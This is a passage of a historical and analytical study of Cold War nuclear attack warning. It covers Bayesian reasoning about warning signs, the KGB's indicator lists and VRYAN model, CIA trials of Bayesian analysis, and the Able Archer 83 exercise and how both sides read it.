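One objection to this arithmetic is that the base rate is a guess. Heuer points out that most intelligence judgements concern one-of-a-kind situations, for which no statistical probability exists. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on American warning systems, concedes that figures based on so little evidence "may be fuzzy". A rate of one month in 10,000 implies about a 5 per cent chance that somebody would have prepared an attack during forty years of Cold War. Some people would find that much too high and others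 much too low.

Analysts who trust intuition instead still have to guess, and their guess may be worse. Heuer reports that working out a detailed scenario makes an event seem more probable because it becomes easier to imagine. Compiling almost two hundred signs of an American attack may have had that effect on the KGB's analysts, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

A more serious objection is that the base rate changes. RAND, an American research institute, notes the general assumption that the risk of nuclear use rises and falls with tension between the United States and Russia. A rate suited to a quiet year would be far too low in a crisis. The table repeats the calculation with higher rates.

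| Chance of attack preparations in a given month | After one sign | After ten signs, wrongly treated as independent | After ten signs, allowing for exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | Almost 100% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | Almost 100% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | Almost 100% | 11% |

At a base rate of one in 100, a single sign raises the probability of an attack to 15 per cent. An attack is still unlikely, but any government would want to know about a risk that large. The objection is therefore a serious one, and a sign that deserves little attention in a calm month may deserve a great deal in a crisis. The table also shows that counting one exercise as ten independent signs distorts the estimate more than even a hundredfold error in the base rate.

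A crisis also makes warning signs more common when no attack is coming, because officials cancel holidays and commanders tighten security. If the sign now appears in 45 per cent of crisis months without an attack, its likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 2. Seeing it then raises the probability of an attack from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. Analysts who raise the base rate because of a crisis but keep the peacetime likelihood ratio will exaggerate the danger.

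Indicator lists can further exaggerate the evidence for an attack by counting the crisis twice. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair on how NORAD, the command responsible for warning of missile attacks on North America, in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a tense period strategic intelligence would already be positive, so a false reading from one faulty sensor could be enough. NORAD was even prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. Tension is a good reason to check a sensor reading more carefully, but it is not evidence that the sensor is working.

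When there is little evidence, the starting odds largely determine the answer. Zlotnick suggested that an analyst who is unsure of those odds may do best to report how far the evidence has moved them. A minister who hears that an attack looks ten times as likely as last month can apply that to his own starting estimate. He still needs that estimate to judge the danger, because ten times a tiny risk may still be a small risk.

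### Blood drives and blood at the border

In late January 2022 Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine. *Officials Say Russia Moved Blood Supplies Near Ukraine, Adding to US Concern* (2022), a Reuters story carried by VOA, cited three unnamed American officials who said the build-up now included blood for treating casualties. Ben Hodges, a retired American general, said this did not guarantee an attack, but that "you would not execute another attack unless you have that in hand". The KGB had also treated blood as a sign of war four decades earlier, though it had much less reason to do so.

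The first difference is how often the sign appears without an attack. Health services regularly appeal for donors, and the KGB's own monthly reports later attributed American blood purchases in the Netherlands to contaminated reserves. Blood does not keep for long, so an army has fewer peacetime reasons to send it to troops near a border. The second difference is whether an attacker could do without the sign. An army invading a large country expects wounded soldiers, but a government planning a surprise missile strike might well avoid a conspicuous national blood campaign. The base rate of attack was also much higher in 2022, because an invasion force was already in place.

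Suppose that a mass blood campaign accompanies half of all preparations for a nuclear attack and occurs in 10 per cent of other months. Its likelihood ratio is 5, so with a base rate of one in 10,000, seeing a campaign raises the probability of an attack to only 0.05 per cent. Now suppose that armies move blood forward before 90 per cent of invasions and during 10 per cent of build-ups that end peacefully. The ratio is 9, so an analyst who already gave a build-up a one in three chance of ending in invasion would raise that to 82 per cent after seeing blood moved forward.

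The second calculation depends on how often a bluffing government would also move blood. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbour might do so to make the threat convincing. If it did so in 45 per cent of bluffs, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would be 50 per cent. In *US officials*, a CNN report by Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance (2022), an American official said that the blood was one element among many and not an absolute indicator. The Jewish Press (2022) quotes the analyst Michael Kofman, who called it a key indicator if true but thought that certain other elements were still missing.

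Ukraine's government denied that Russia had moved any blood. Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops* (2022) describes a defence ministry statement that called such stories psychological warfare intended to spread panic. The defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, saw no significant military difference from the previous spring, apart from the situation in Belarus. That build-up had ended without an invasion, so his comparison was much like the one Israeli officers made about the SIM cards the following year.

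The American officials had good reason to take the report about the blood seriously before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, because it concerned a particular army that was already in position and would need the blood if it fought. The invasion does not prove that the report was true, and one case cannot establish a likelihood ratio.

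## Turning many signs into one judgement: counts, weights and computer models

Once a warning service has collected its signs, someone has to judge what they mean together. The American air defence staff at Colorado Springs counted plugs on a wall board. Analysts can also weight each sign and add up the weights, calculate a probability, or argue over which explanation best fits the evidence. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same reports.

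### One set of signs, scored four ways

Suppose a Soviet analyst follows four signs from the KGB's catalogue: a full car park at the White House, bans on soldiers' leave, transport aircraft flying troops to Europe, and crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that are not normally on alert. In October he learns of the first three, and a reliable source confirms that no crews are loading weapons. In March he learns that crews are loading weapons and confirms that the other three signs are absent. The figures below are invented.

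A simple count gives October three signs and March one. If three signs trigger an alarm, the analyst will sound it in October and do nothing in March.

A weighted sum lets some signs count for more than others:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if observers have seen the sign and 0 if they have not, and each w is the weight analysts gave it in advance. If the weights are 1 for the cars, 2 for the leave bans, 2 for the flights and 10 for the loading of weapons, October scores 5 and March scores 10. A threshold of 8 therefore produces an alarm only in March.

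The score depends heavily on how the compilers wrote the list. If they had added six more signs of an ordinary exercise, each with a weight of 1, October could have scored 11, more than March, without any change in what the Americans were doing. The formula also gives zero to a sign that nobody checked, the same as to one that observers have ruled out.

To update a probability with Bayes' rule, an analyst needs a base rate and likelihood ratios. Suppose attacks occur in one month in 10,000. Suppose also that the cars, leave bans and flights appear together before half of all attacks and in 5 per cent of other months, mostly because of exercises, so their joint likelihood ratio is 10. Crews load weapons before 80 per cent of attacks and in one ordinary month in a thousand, independently of the other signs. Confirming that they have not loaded weapons therefore cuts the odds of an attack to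 about a fifth of their previous value. For October the combined ratio is 2, which raises the probability of an attack from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent.

In March the loading of weapons has a ratio of 800. The absence of the other signs is only moderate evidence against an attack, because an attacker might use forces already on alert. If that absence divides the odds by four, the combined ratio is 200 and the probability of an attack is about 2 per cent. An attack is still unlikely, but it is a hundred times more likely than in October.

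| Method | October | March |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted score | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of attack | 0.02% | 2% |
| Argument between explanations | An exercise explains everything seen | Find out whether the weapons are real |

A weighted score can be made equivalent to a probability. Analysts who take logarithms of the likelihood ratios can add them instead of multiplying:

log(revised odds) = log(prior odds) + the sum of log(likelihood ratios)

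In base-10 logarithms, a base rate of one in 10,000 is about −4. In March the loading of weapons adds 2.9 and the absence of the other signs subtracts 0.6. The total is −1.7, or odds of about 1 to 50. A weighted score is therefore sound if its weights are logarithms of likelihood ratios, it starts from the base rate, it counts confirmed absences against an attack, and analysts have grouped signs that share a cause. Weights that a committee chooses by feel are unlikely to meet these conditions.

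*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) describes Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, which starts with rival explanations instead of signs. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, asks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and sets aside evidence that fits them all equally. He then tries to disprove the explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. Finally, he names future observations that would change his mind.

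In October the cars, leave bans and flights fit an exercise as well as an attack, so they do little to distinguish the two. In March the analyst would have to consider an attack, a drill with dummy weapons, a defensive alert and a mistaken report. The method doesn't produce a number, but he can use it to work out what to ask next. However, it cannot lead him to an explanation that nobody has listed, and if he merely adds up the inconsistencies, he is counting again. In an experiment published in 2019, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it might increase inconsistency and error.

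The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), recommended a version of this method that also takes account of the harm from being wrong. The board was reviewing how American agencies had explained Soviet behaviour in the early 1980s, and it set out three explanations: Moscow was spreading propaganda, Kremlin factions were exaggerating the danger for their own purposes, or Soviet leaders really feared an American first strike. The board said analysts should have given each explanation two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

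The board accepted that in 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought propaganda or factional struggle more likely than fear. But mistaking propaganda for fear would probably have done little harm, while the opposite mistake could have led the Americans into provocative exercises. This is a good reason for caution even when the dangerous explanation is less likely. Moscow, however, also had to weigh the harm from wrongly believing that an attack was coming.

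### Grabo on computers

In 1972 many people hoped that computers would take over some of this work. Grabo, who claimed no expertise in computing, devoted a chapter of her handbook to the subject. She thought computers were best at problems that repeat or have an exact answer. Warning analysts work with incomplete facts on crises that are mostly new, and they have to judge what other people will decide. Grabo thought it could be quite dangerous to rely heavily on a computer's "judgment" in such cases.

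She thought the most critical decision would probably be what to enter into the computer. Analysts can select indications to support completely different conclusions, and a computer would reach whichever one the selection favoured. The person making the selection would not normally be very senior or experienced, yet could in theory influence the outcome more than the policymaker. She also suspected that a computer would be easier to deceive than a good analyst. An enemy who wants to hide a plan supplies plenty of consistent evidence for a false one, and a machine that judges by quantity would tend to accept that evidence.

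Grabo's practical objection was that people would fall behind with data entry. In a crisis, analysts could barely keep up with reading and reporting, so the computer's data would be most out of date when analysts most needed it. She made an exception for data from sensors, which machines could bring together almost instantly.

She also wanted computers to store what she called "the language of war", meaning the enemy's terms for alerts and mobilisation, the cover names of inactive units, the locations of wartime headquarters and even soldiers' slang. During the Cuban missile crisis, reports arrived that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one". Those responsible for American warning could not find out through ordinary channels whether this was the highest or lowest state of readiness. The answer was in Soviet documents the Americans already had, but they found it only after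 the crisis. A computer that could find that answer would have helped the analysts more than one that added up their indications, because an analyst who misunderstands a sign will also give it the wrong weight.

### The CIA's trials of Bayesian analysis

CIA analysts were meanwhile testing a method in which people made the judgements and a machine did the arithmetic. Zlotnick (1972), in *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, describes how it differed from ordinary analysis. The analyst had to put numbers on judgements he would usually express in words. He assumed that each hypothesis was true in turn and asked how likely the evidence would then be, rather than asking what the evidence proved. He judged each item of evidence separately, and the judgements were then combined mathematically.

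Zlotnick gives the example of a report that foreign troops have moved to a border. If the analyst thinks such a report is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, he enters a likelihood ratio of 2 into the machine. If he had put the chance of war at 10 per cent, he would then raise it to about 18 per cent.

There was some reason to have a machine, rather than the analyst, combine the evidence. In experiments with coloured poker chips during the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people usually changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required. But the machine could also magnify small disagreements between analysts. If one analyst gives each of ten independent reports a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and another gives each a ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios produces about 58 for the first analyst and 1,024 for the second.

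One trial concerned the Soviet Union and China, whose troops had fought on their border in March 1969. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, compares conventional and Bayesian ways of judging, in August of that year, whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's young nuclear capability within the next month. The deadline made this question much easier to check than anything in RYaN's instructions, because everyone would know the answer a month later. An officer looking for an attack at some unspecified time can never be proved wrong.

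The attack did not come, so it is hard to tell which method was better. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower scores are better. An analyst who had said 5 per cent would score 0.0025, and one who had said 20 per cent would score 0.04. Yet the real risk might have been 20 per cent, since an event with that probability fails to happen four times out of five. A fair test needs many cases, including some where the feared attack happens.

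The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method for about three years in the mid-1970s. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (Schweitzer, 1976) lists the subjects it covered, including the chance of a major North Vietnamese offensive in the dry season of 1974 and of fighting between the Soviet Union and China from that summer. The office combined Bayes' rule with an adaptation of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their estimates separately, see the others' estimates and can then revise their own. Schweitzer credits the two techniques equally for the project's success.

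These cases have the same limitation as Fisk's. The offensive that conquered South Vietnam came in 1975, a year after the season being forecast, and the Soviet Union and China did not go to war. An office that correctly forecast a quiet season in 1974 still had to make a new forecast for the next one. The trials do show that working analysts could use the method on real problems for years. The method also let analysts who disagreed see whether they had started from different odds or had read a particular report differently, which was useful regardless of its accuracy.

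Schweitzer called his approach "one very modest method" of adding statistics to traditional analysis. He did not expect mathematical models to do better until they were at least as complex and flexible as an expert's mental model, which he thought was itself far from adequate.

### VRYAN and the balance of power

In its 1990 report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a computer model called VRYAN, which the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using before the end of the decade. The name is the Russian abbreviation for a surprise nuclear missile attack. KGB officials reportedly told the Politburo that the balance between the superpowers had become too complicated for them to assess without such a model.

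VRYAN reportedly held 40,000 weighted elements. The board did not know what the elements were, but had heard they came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. Economists and military specialists helped, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo received monthly reports based on the results.

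The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union on the same scale. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, that 70 would give a desirable margin, and that 40 would be critical. By 1984 the Soviet rating had reportedly fallen to 45.

If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also relays a claim, whose source remains censored, that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. The board itself, however, thought the model was apparently not tied to any military plans, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the ratings.

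A model like this is meant to show whether the United States is strong enough to be tempted to attack, while the KGB's catalogue of signs is meant to show whether an attack is being prepared. A rating built from budgets and labour figures would change over months or years, and an exercise or a late meeting at the White House would hardly affect it, but signs of attack can appear overnight. In Bayesian terms, the rating could at most help set the base rate, and the signs would be the new evidence. If analysts combined them this way, a falling rating would make every later sign look more alarming.

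The model's premise was that decisive superiority might lead the United States to attack. The strongest evidence against this was already available, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In 1984 the rating had already fallen well below the supposedly safe level of 60, and again no attack followed.

Total power is also a poor measure of whether a country can deter a nuclear strike. Deterrence depends on whether enough of a state's missiles would survive to retaliate, so a state with half its rival's economy may be quite safe and a richer one may be vulnerable. The board blurred this distinction when it cited recent simulations by American intelligence that approximated VRYAN. It believed the model would have shown that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads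 it needed for its wartime objectives. That result would matter to Soviet planners, but it is a calculation about surviving weapons and cannot be inferred from a national power rating of 45.

The thresholds could not have been as precise as they look. Suppose a model had only two elements, and the Soviet Union had 70 per cent of American military strength and 30 per cent of American economic strength. The total would be 45 if the military element had three-eighths of the weight, but 40 if it had a quarter. A change in the experts' opinion about weights could therefore take the country to the critical level even if nothing in the world had changed. With 40,000 elements, nobody could easily notice such a change, since one person spending a minute on each would need about four months of working days.

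The board suggested that Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, may have found a supposedly scientific number especially convincing, but it could not establish how much VRYAN influenced them. According to a 1988 American intelligence estimate, the model's results may have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

### A working model or a research project?

No Soviet document describing VRYAN has come to light. The East German files give a different impression of the KGB's computing. Fischer, writing with Schaefer and colleagues, found references to software problems that were apparently never solved. He also looked for a tipping point, a number of signs that would have led the services to predict an attack, but concluded, "We don't know, and the documents don't tell us."

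Much of the research behind RYaN in 1983 was about using computers in intelligence, according to Miles. An East German document from that February calls the programme a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation". Officials across the Warsaw Pact doubted whether machines could do the work. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, remarked in 1985 that American computers often mistook flocks of geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought that a Soviet system would deserve the same scepticism. Miles concludes that nobody would have trusted RYaN in 1983 as grounds for a pre-emptive strike.

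Markus Wolf's note of August 1984 attributes a much-quoted remark, that Soviet plans for computers were in danger of never being carried out, to his visitor Lev Shapkin, a KGB general. Shapkin had just watched a demonstration of East German computers and was advising his hosts. He told them that Soviet experience showed what could happen if the mathematics, software and compatibility were not worked out in advance. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) wrongly attributes the remark to Wolf, describing it as made "snidely", and Miles also treats it as East German criticism. Because Shapkin made it, the remark is weak evidence of East German scepticism, but it is better evidence than an East German jibe would have been that the KGB's own projects had run into trouble.

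Shapkin also told the East Germans that the KGB needed reliable technology to transmit and evaluate reports in real time, and had revised its research and procurement plans to get it. So in the summer of 1984, the KGB was still planning a computer system to process signs of attack.

This does not rule out VRYAN. The KGB may have had a working model of relative power but no working system for handling signs, and it did not have to show the East Germans everything it had. The model is easy to confuse with the whole RYaN programme, because some documents call the programme VRYaN too. Jones and colleagues state that the model's 40,000 factors included indicators reported by agents abroad. The board mentions military, political and economic factors in its description of the data, and admits that it had not seen the individual elements.

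Other evidence for the model is thin. Oleg Gordievsky also reported a large computer model that gave numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence rather than the KGB. In November 1983 American officials circulated an article about a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the balance of forces. The National Security Archive (2013) suggests this may have been the same computer. But the covering memorandum was about the Soviet use of historical data in military analysis and came with a study of planning norms for ground forces, so the article may have described a tool for planning battles.

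The KGB probably had some kind of model for comparing national power, since American intelligence accepted the reports of it after years of doubt. The exact ratings and thresholds are less certain. There is no good evidence that a computer was adding up lit windows and blood drives in 1983, or that any score would have set off a Soviet attack.

### Learning the signs from past wars

The KGB's experts had to guess how much each factor mattered. Statisticians try to estimate this from past cases. They give a computer the records of many countries over many years, including whether a conflict followed, and it finds the weights that best separate the years before a conflict from the rest. A common method, logistic regression, turns the weighted sum into a probability:

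probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here b sets the probability when every x is zero, so the starting risk also comes from the data.

In 2010 the political scientist Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model of civil wars and collapses of democracy between 1955 and 2003. It used only a few facts about each country, including its type of government, infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring states. It was more than 80 per cent accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that would suffer such a crisis from those that would stay stable.

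This is a good result, but most of the model's warnings could still be false. Suppose that 3 of 160 countries are heading for a crisis and that the model classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It will identify two or three of the countries in danger and wrongly flag about 31 of the 157 stable ones. An aid agency might find such a shortlist useful, since it can look more closely at about 34 countries, but a government deciding whether to send troops would need much better evidence.

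A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it can also stop a model from raising any alarms at all. Also in 2010, the political scientist Michael Ward and colleagues tested a well-known statistical model of civil war with an alarm threshold of 50 per cent. It identified none of the 107 outbreaks in the data its designers had used.

Forecasters have since moved from yearly to monthly data. ViEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In 2025 its team described a contest in which researchers had to forecast a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each, instead of a single figure. Such forecasts are more useful for warning because a single best estimate can hide a small chance of a disastrous escalation. Recent fighting is one of the best predictors of more fighting, so these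 systems do better in countries already at war than in peaceful ones, where a warning would be most valuable.

No such method can learn the signs of a surprise nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. A program trained on the record since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, could be right every time by always predicting no attack. The record also does not establish the base rate, meaning the chance of an attack in any given month. More than 900 months have passed without an attack, but even if the chance had been one in 300 every month, the probability of 900 months without one would have been about 5 per cent.

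Designers could instead train a program on conventional invasions or simulated nuclear wars. If they used invasions, its warnings would depend on signs of a slow build-up, which a missile strike does not need. The KGB's compilers relied on the German invasion of 1941 in much the same way. If they used simulations, its warnings would reflect what the people who wrote the simulations already believed about how a nuclear war would start.

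Military developers have therefore also tried software that learns what is normal and reports departures from it, which requires no examples of an attack. In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, who then led NORAD and US Northern Command, described a series of trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The software searched satellite images and other data for changes, such as a submarine preparing to leave port, and alerted analysts so they could look again. VanHerck said that it could give commanders days of notice rather than minutes or hours. He gave no figures for false alerts or missed events.

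The KGB's catalogue also included missile submarines leaving port, but rarely gave a normal figure for comparison. Software can establish that baseline by recording every departure for years, but it can't explain why the pattern has changed, and a large exercise is as unusual as preparations for war. Even if a system wrongly flags each site on only one day in a thousand, watching 1,000 sites will produce about one false alert a day.

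Armed forces are adopting this kind of software anyway, since it has other uses. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir to combine intelligence, find targets and help plan operations. Faster processing resolves one of Grabo's objections, because analysts no longer have to type in every report during a crisis, but her worry about deception still applies. If the software keeps updating its baseline for normal activity from recent data, an enemy that builds up its forces slowly, or repeats the same exercise every few months, can cause it to classify preparations for an attack as routine.

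## The NATO exercise Able Archer 83 as a test of both sides' lists

Every autumn NATO ended a series of manoeuvres with Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise came at a tense time, two months after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and shortly before the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany. KGB officers had orders to watch for signs of a surprise attack, and the exercise would include several of those signs. Part of the Soviet air force went on alert, but the American warning system missed most of this activity.

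### The exercise

NATO's planners based the exercise's scenario on the real tensions of the year. In it, as Miles describes it, the Soviet Union started proxy wars with the United States in Iran, Syria and Yemen in early 1983, and by early autumn Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November they crossed from East into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. When those failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack deep into Warsaw Pact territory.

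Writers disagree about when the exercise began. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board dates it from 7 to 11 November. Perroots, the general who was then intelligence chief of American air forces in Europe, recalled a start on the morning of 3 November in his *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), written as he retired. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, and Nate Jones of the National Security Archive debate the date in an exchange of letters, published by Unredacted as *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017). Barrass prefers 2 to 11 November because the Soviet General Staff had set 2 November as the date for some of its own forces to go on higher alert, although the fictional invasion began on 4 November and the nuclear part of the exercise on 7 November. Jones favours 7 November, the date given in an American air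 force report from December 1983.

Soviet observers had seen most of this before, but NATO had made some changes. In earlier years the exercise had started with its forces already at General Alert. This time, messages sent before the exercise moved them on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert, so NATO would have seemed to a listener to be preparing for war. Headquarters also tested new procedures for passing release orders to their units. Jones and colleagues add that commands moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones, and that some participants mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes".

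According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, the vice president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO's supreme commander out of the exercise as a precaution, to make clear it was only a rehearsal. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, did not take part either. Her diary for that week is full of ordinary meetings, and she spent two days in Bonn.

It is less clear whether any real weapons units joined in. Jones cites an American sergeant who recalled taking missiles and launchers into the woods around Ulm and Heilbronn. The advisory board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Barrass objects that neither account has a date and that smaller nuclear drills went on all year. He thinks many writers have confused Able Archer with the field exercises that came before it. The missiles would have been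 Pershing 1As, an older type that could not reach the Soviet Union from West Germany.

### The exercise on the KGB's list

The surviving KGB catalogue dates from 1984, so it cannot show which signs the KGB was watching for in November 1983. Its compilers may have added entries because of what they saw that autumn. But it gives a fair idea of how an exercise like Able Archer 83 would look to someone checking for listed warning signs.

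| Event in autumn 1983 | Similar sign in the 1984 catalogue | How real the event was |
|---|---|---|
| 170 flights, keeping radio silence, brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe | Transport aircraft fly troops from the United States to Europe | Real, but part of the wider autumn manoeuvres |
| NATO forces went from normal readiness to General Alert | NATO raises its state of alert | Simulated |
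| Headquarters practised consulting on nuclear weapons and releasing them | Commanders ask to use nuclear weapons | Simulated |
| Commands moved to alternate war headquarters | Unusual activity at NATO headquarters | Part of the exercise |
| Crews took Pershing missiles into the woods | Pershing batteries move into their areas of operation | Real launchers, uncertain date |
| Aircraft taxied out with dummy warheads | Crews load nuclear weapons onto aircraft not normally on alert | Dummies, uncertain date |

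A simple count would give six signs, some among the most serious in the catalogue, but one series of exercises explains them all. The KGB also suspected that an exercise might be cover for an attack. The political leaders who would have had to order an attack were not taking part, so watching them would have given little support to that suspicion.

KGB officers abroad had only the telegram of February 1983 to go by. It described NATO's nuclear consultations as probably a stage of immediate preparation for an attack, and Able Archer 83 rehearsed such consultations. An officer who learned of them would have had to report them, and Moscow would have had to work out that they were part of an exercise.

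Moscow had a better way than the list to tell an exercise from preparations for an attack. Geli Batenin, who served on the Soviet General Staff, later said that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly signal with which NATO checked its nuclear release circuits, and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles reports that Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, confirmed this. An exercise should never produce a genuine release order, so the absence of one would have outweighed any number of matching entries on the list. But a real order would have left very little time to react, and none ever came to test whether the listeners could recognise it.

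### The Soviet response

On the evening of 2 November, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Perroots read about it on the morning of 5 November in a report from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Extra staff were to keep the divisional and regimental command posts running around the clock. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' notice to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

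One squadron, at Neuruppin, then asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, which suggested that they were arming for war. Someone compiling an indicator list would hardly have thought to include such a request, which meant something only to people who knew how the aircraft normally flew.

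The agency reported on 2 December that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert. Marshal Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had given the order, and the alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also reported that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November Soviet commanders stopped all flights except those collecting intelligence, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. More than 36 intelligence flights went out over the northern seas, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Soviet forces had usually responded to the exercise by collecting more intelligence and raising readiness at some garrisons, but the board had seen no earlier response on this scale.

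Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer in London who was working for the British, reported that Moscow also responded with an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, sent to KGB stations in Western Europe on 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which). According to the board's version, the telegram told officers to report on the alert and look for signs of an impending nuclear attack. Soviet military intelligence sent its own stations similar messages. Gordievsky concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to nuclear war might already have begun.

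### Was Moscow afraid?

The American intelligence agencies first jointly assessed the Soviet response in May 1984, six months after the exercise. They described it as "somewhat greater than usual" and treated it as a counter-exercise. They believed strongly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They reasoned that a government expecting a nuclear attack would have readied all its forces, but Moscow had alerted only selected air units.

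Such an argument from missing signs depends on how much the analysts could observe. According to the advisory board, they apparently assumed that any unit they had no information about had not raised its readiness. They also admitted that they could not examine in detail how Soviet officials judged recent NATO exercises. Later in the text they conceded that the Soviet talk of war might reflect real worry, but they stated their main judgement without qualification. A government afraid of provoking an attack might also prepare in only a few places, and some intelligence officials later told the board that this could have been what they were seeing.

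In June William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent Reagan a different view from his warning staff, listing what he called a "stunning array of indicators". Casey argued that some of them deserved more weight than threatening speeches. The Soviet Union had stopped lending army transport for the harvest and was keeping soldiers in service for longer, which hurt the economy and made the troops unhappy. A government that was only bluffing would have less reason to take such measures. Reagan found the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, wondered why Moscow had not raised its fears through diplomats if they were real.

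A second estimate, in August, repeated the May judgement in almost the same words. It attributed the unusual activity to long-term plans, which is a reasonable reply to Casey because planned military programmes are expensive too. It also gave ordinary explanations for nearly all the individual signs, but at least one of these proved doubtful. The estimate attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a single exercise, but the posts kept operating long after it had ended.

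The British took the possibility of Soviet fear more seriously. In April 1984 Thatcher asked her intelligence committee to consider urgently how to raise the subject with the Americans. A British document from that May refers to "an unprecedented Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83". State Department intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union was running a propaganda campaign, and some Americans suspected the British of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language. According to Jones and colleagues, the version of the May estimate that NATO allies received left out every mention of Able Archer.

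The advisory board wrote in 1990 that it had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". It thought Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack. The board acknowledged that American intelligence had found no evidence of large-scale preparations, and thought the mixed response might reflect Moscow's uncertainty about NATO's intentions. Jones (2013) stated more firmly that the Kremlin leadership feared a full-scale war with the West.

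Miles tested this against papers from Warsaw Pact archives, which the board did not have. He found that Warsaw Pact analysts had followed the 1980 and 1981 exercises calmly, although they knew that NATO was practising the start of a nuclear war. An East German military study set out the 1983 script in advance, including five days of limited nuclear strikes. The study described the nuclear ending as "a function of the exercise's objectives", not NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence later wrote barely more than a page about Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war.

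There is also little evidence that Soviet leaders were alarmed. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner went down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it dealt with domestic business. Kryuchkov later called the airliner incident the most dangerous episode of the decade. Georgi Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, twice said that the exercise had never come to his attention. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered "great tension" in 1983 but no war scare.

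This silence is good evidence about the Politburo, because if its members had expected a nuclear attack that week, they would probably have met, and at least one of them would probably have mentioned it in later years. The silence is weaker evidence about the commanders who armed the aircraft, since they might have taken precautions without the whole Politburo discussing them. The East German and Czechoslovak papers show what Moscow's allies thought, but the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Interviews given decades later are not much help. In 2015 Rupp said that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass advises treating this claim with caution, and the same caution should apply to retired officials who remember being calm.

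The date the alert ended also matters. Miles puts it on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear. If he is right, Soviet commanders relaxed just as a disguised attack became most likely, which would be very strange if they feared one. But according to the advisory board, the halt in flying lasted until 10 November and the alert was over by 11 November, the last day of the exercise. Those dates are consistent with commanders waiting until the danger seemed to have passed.

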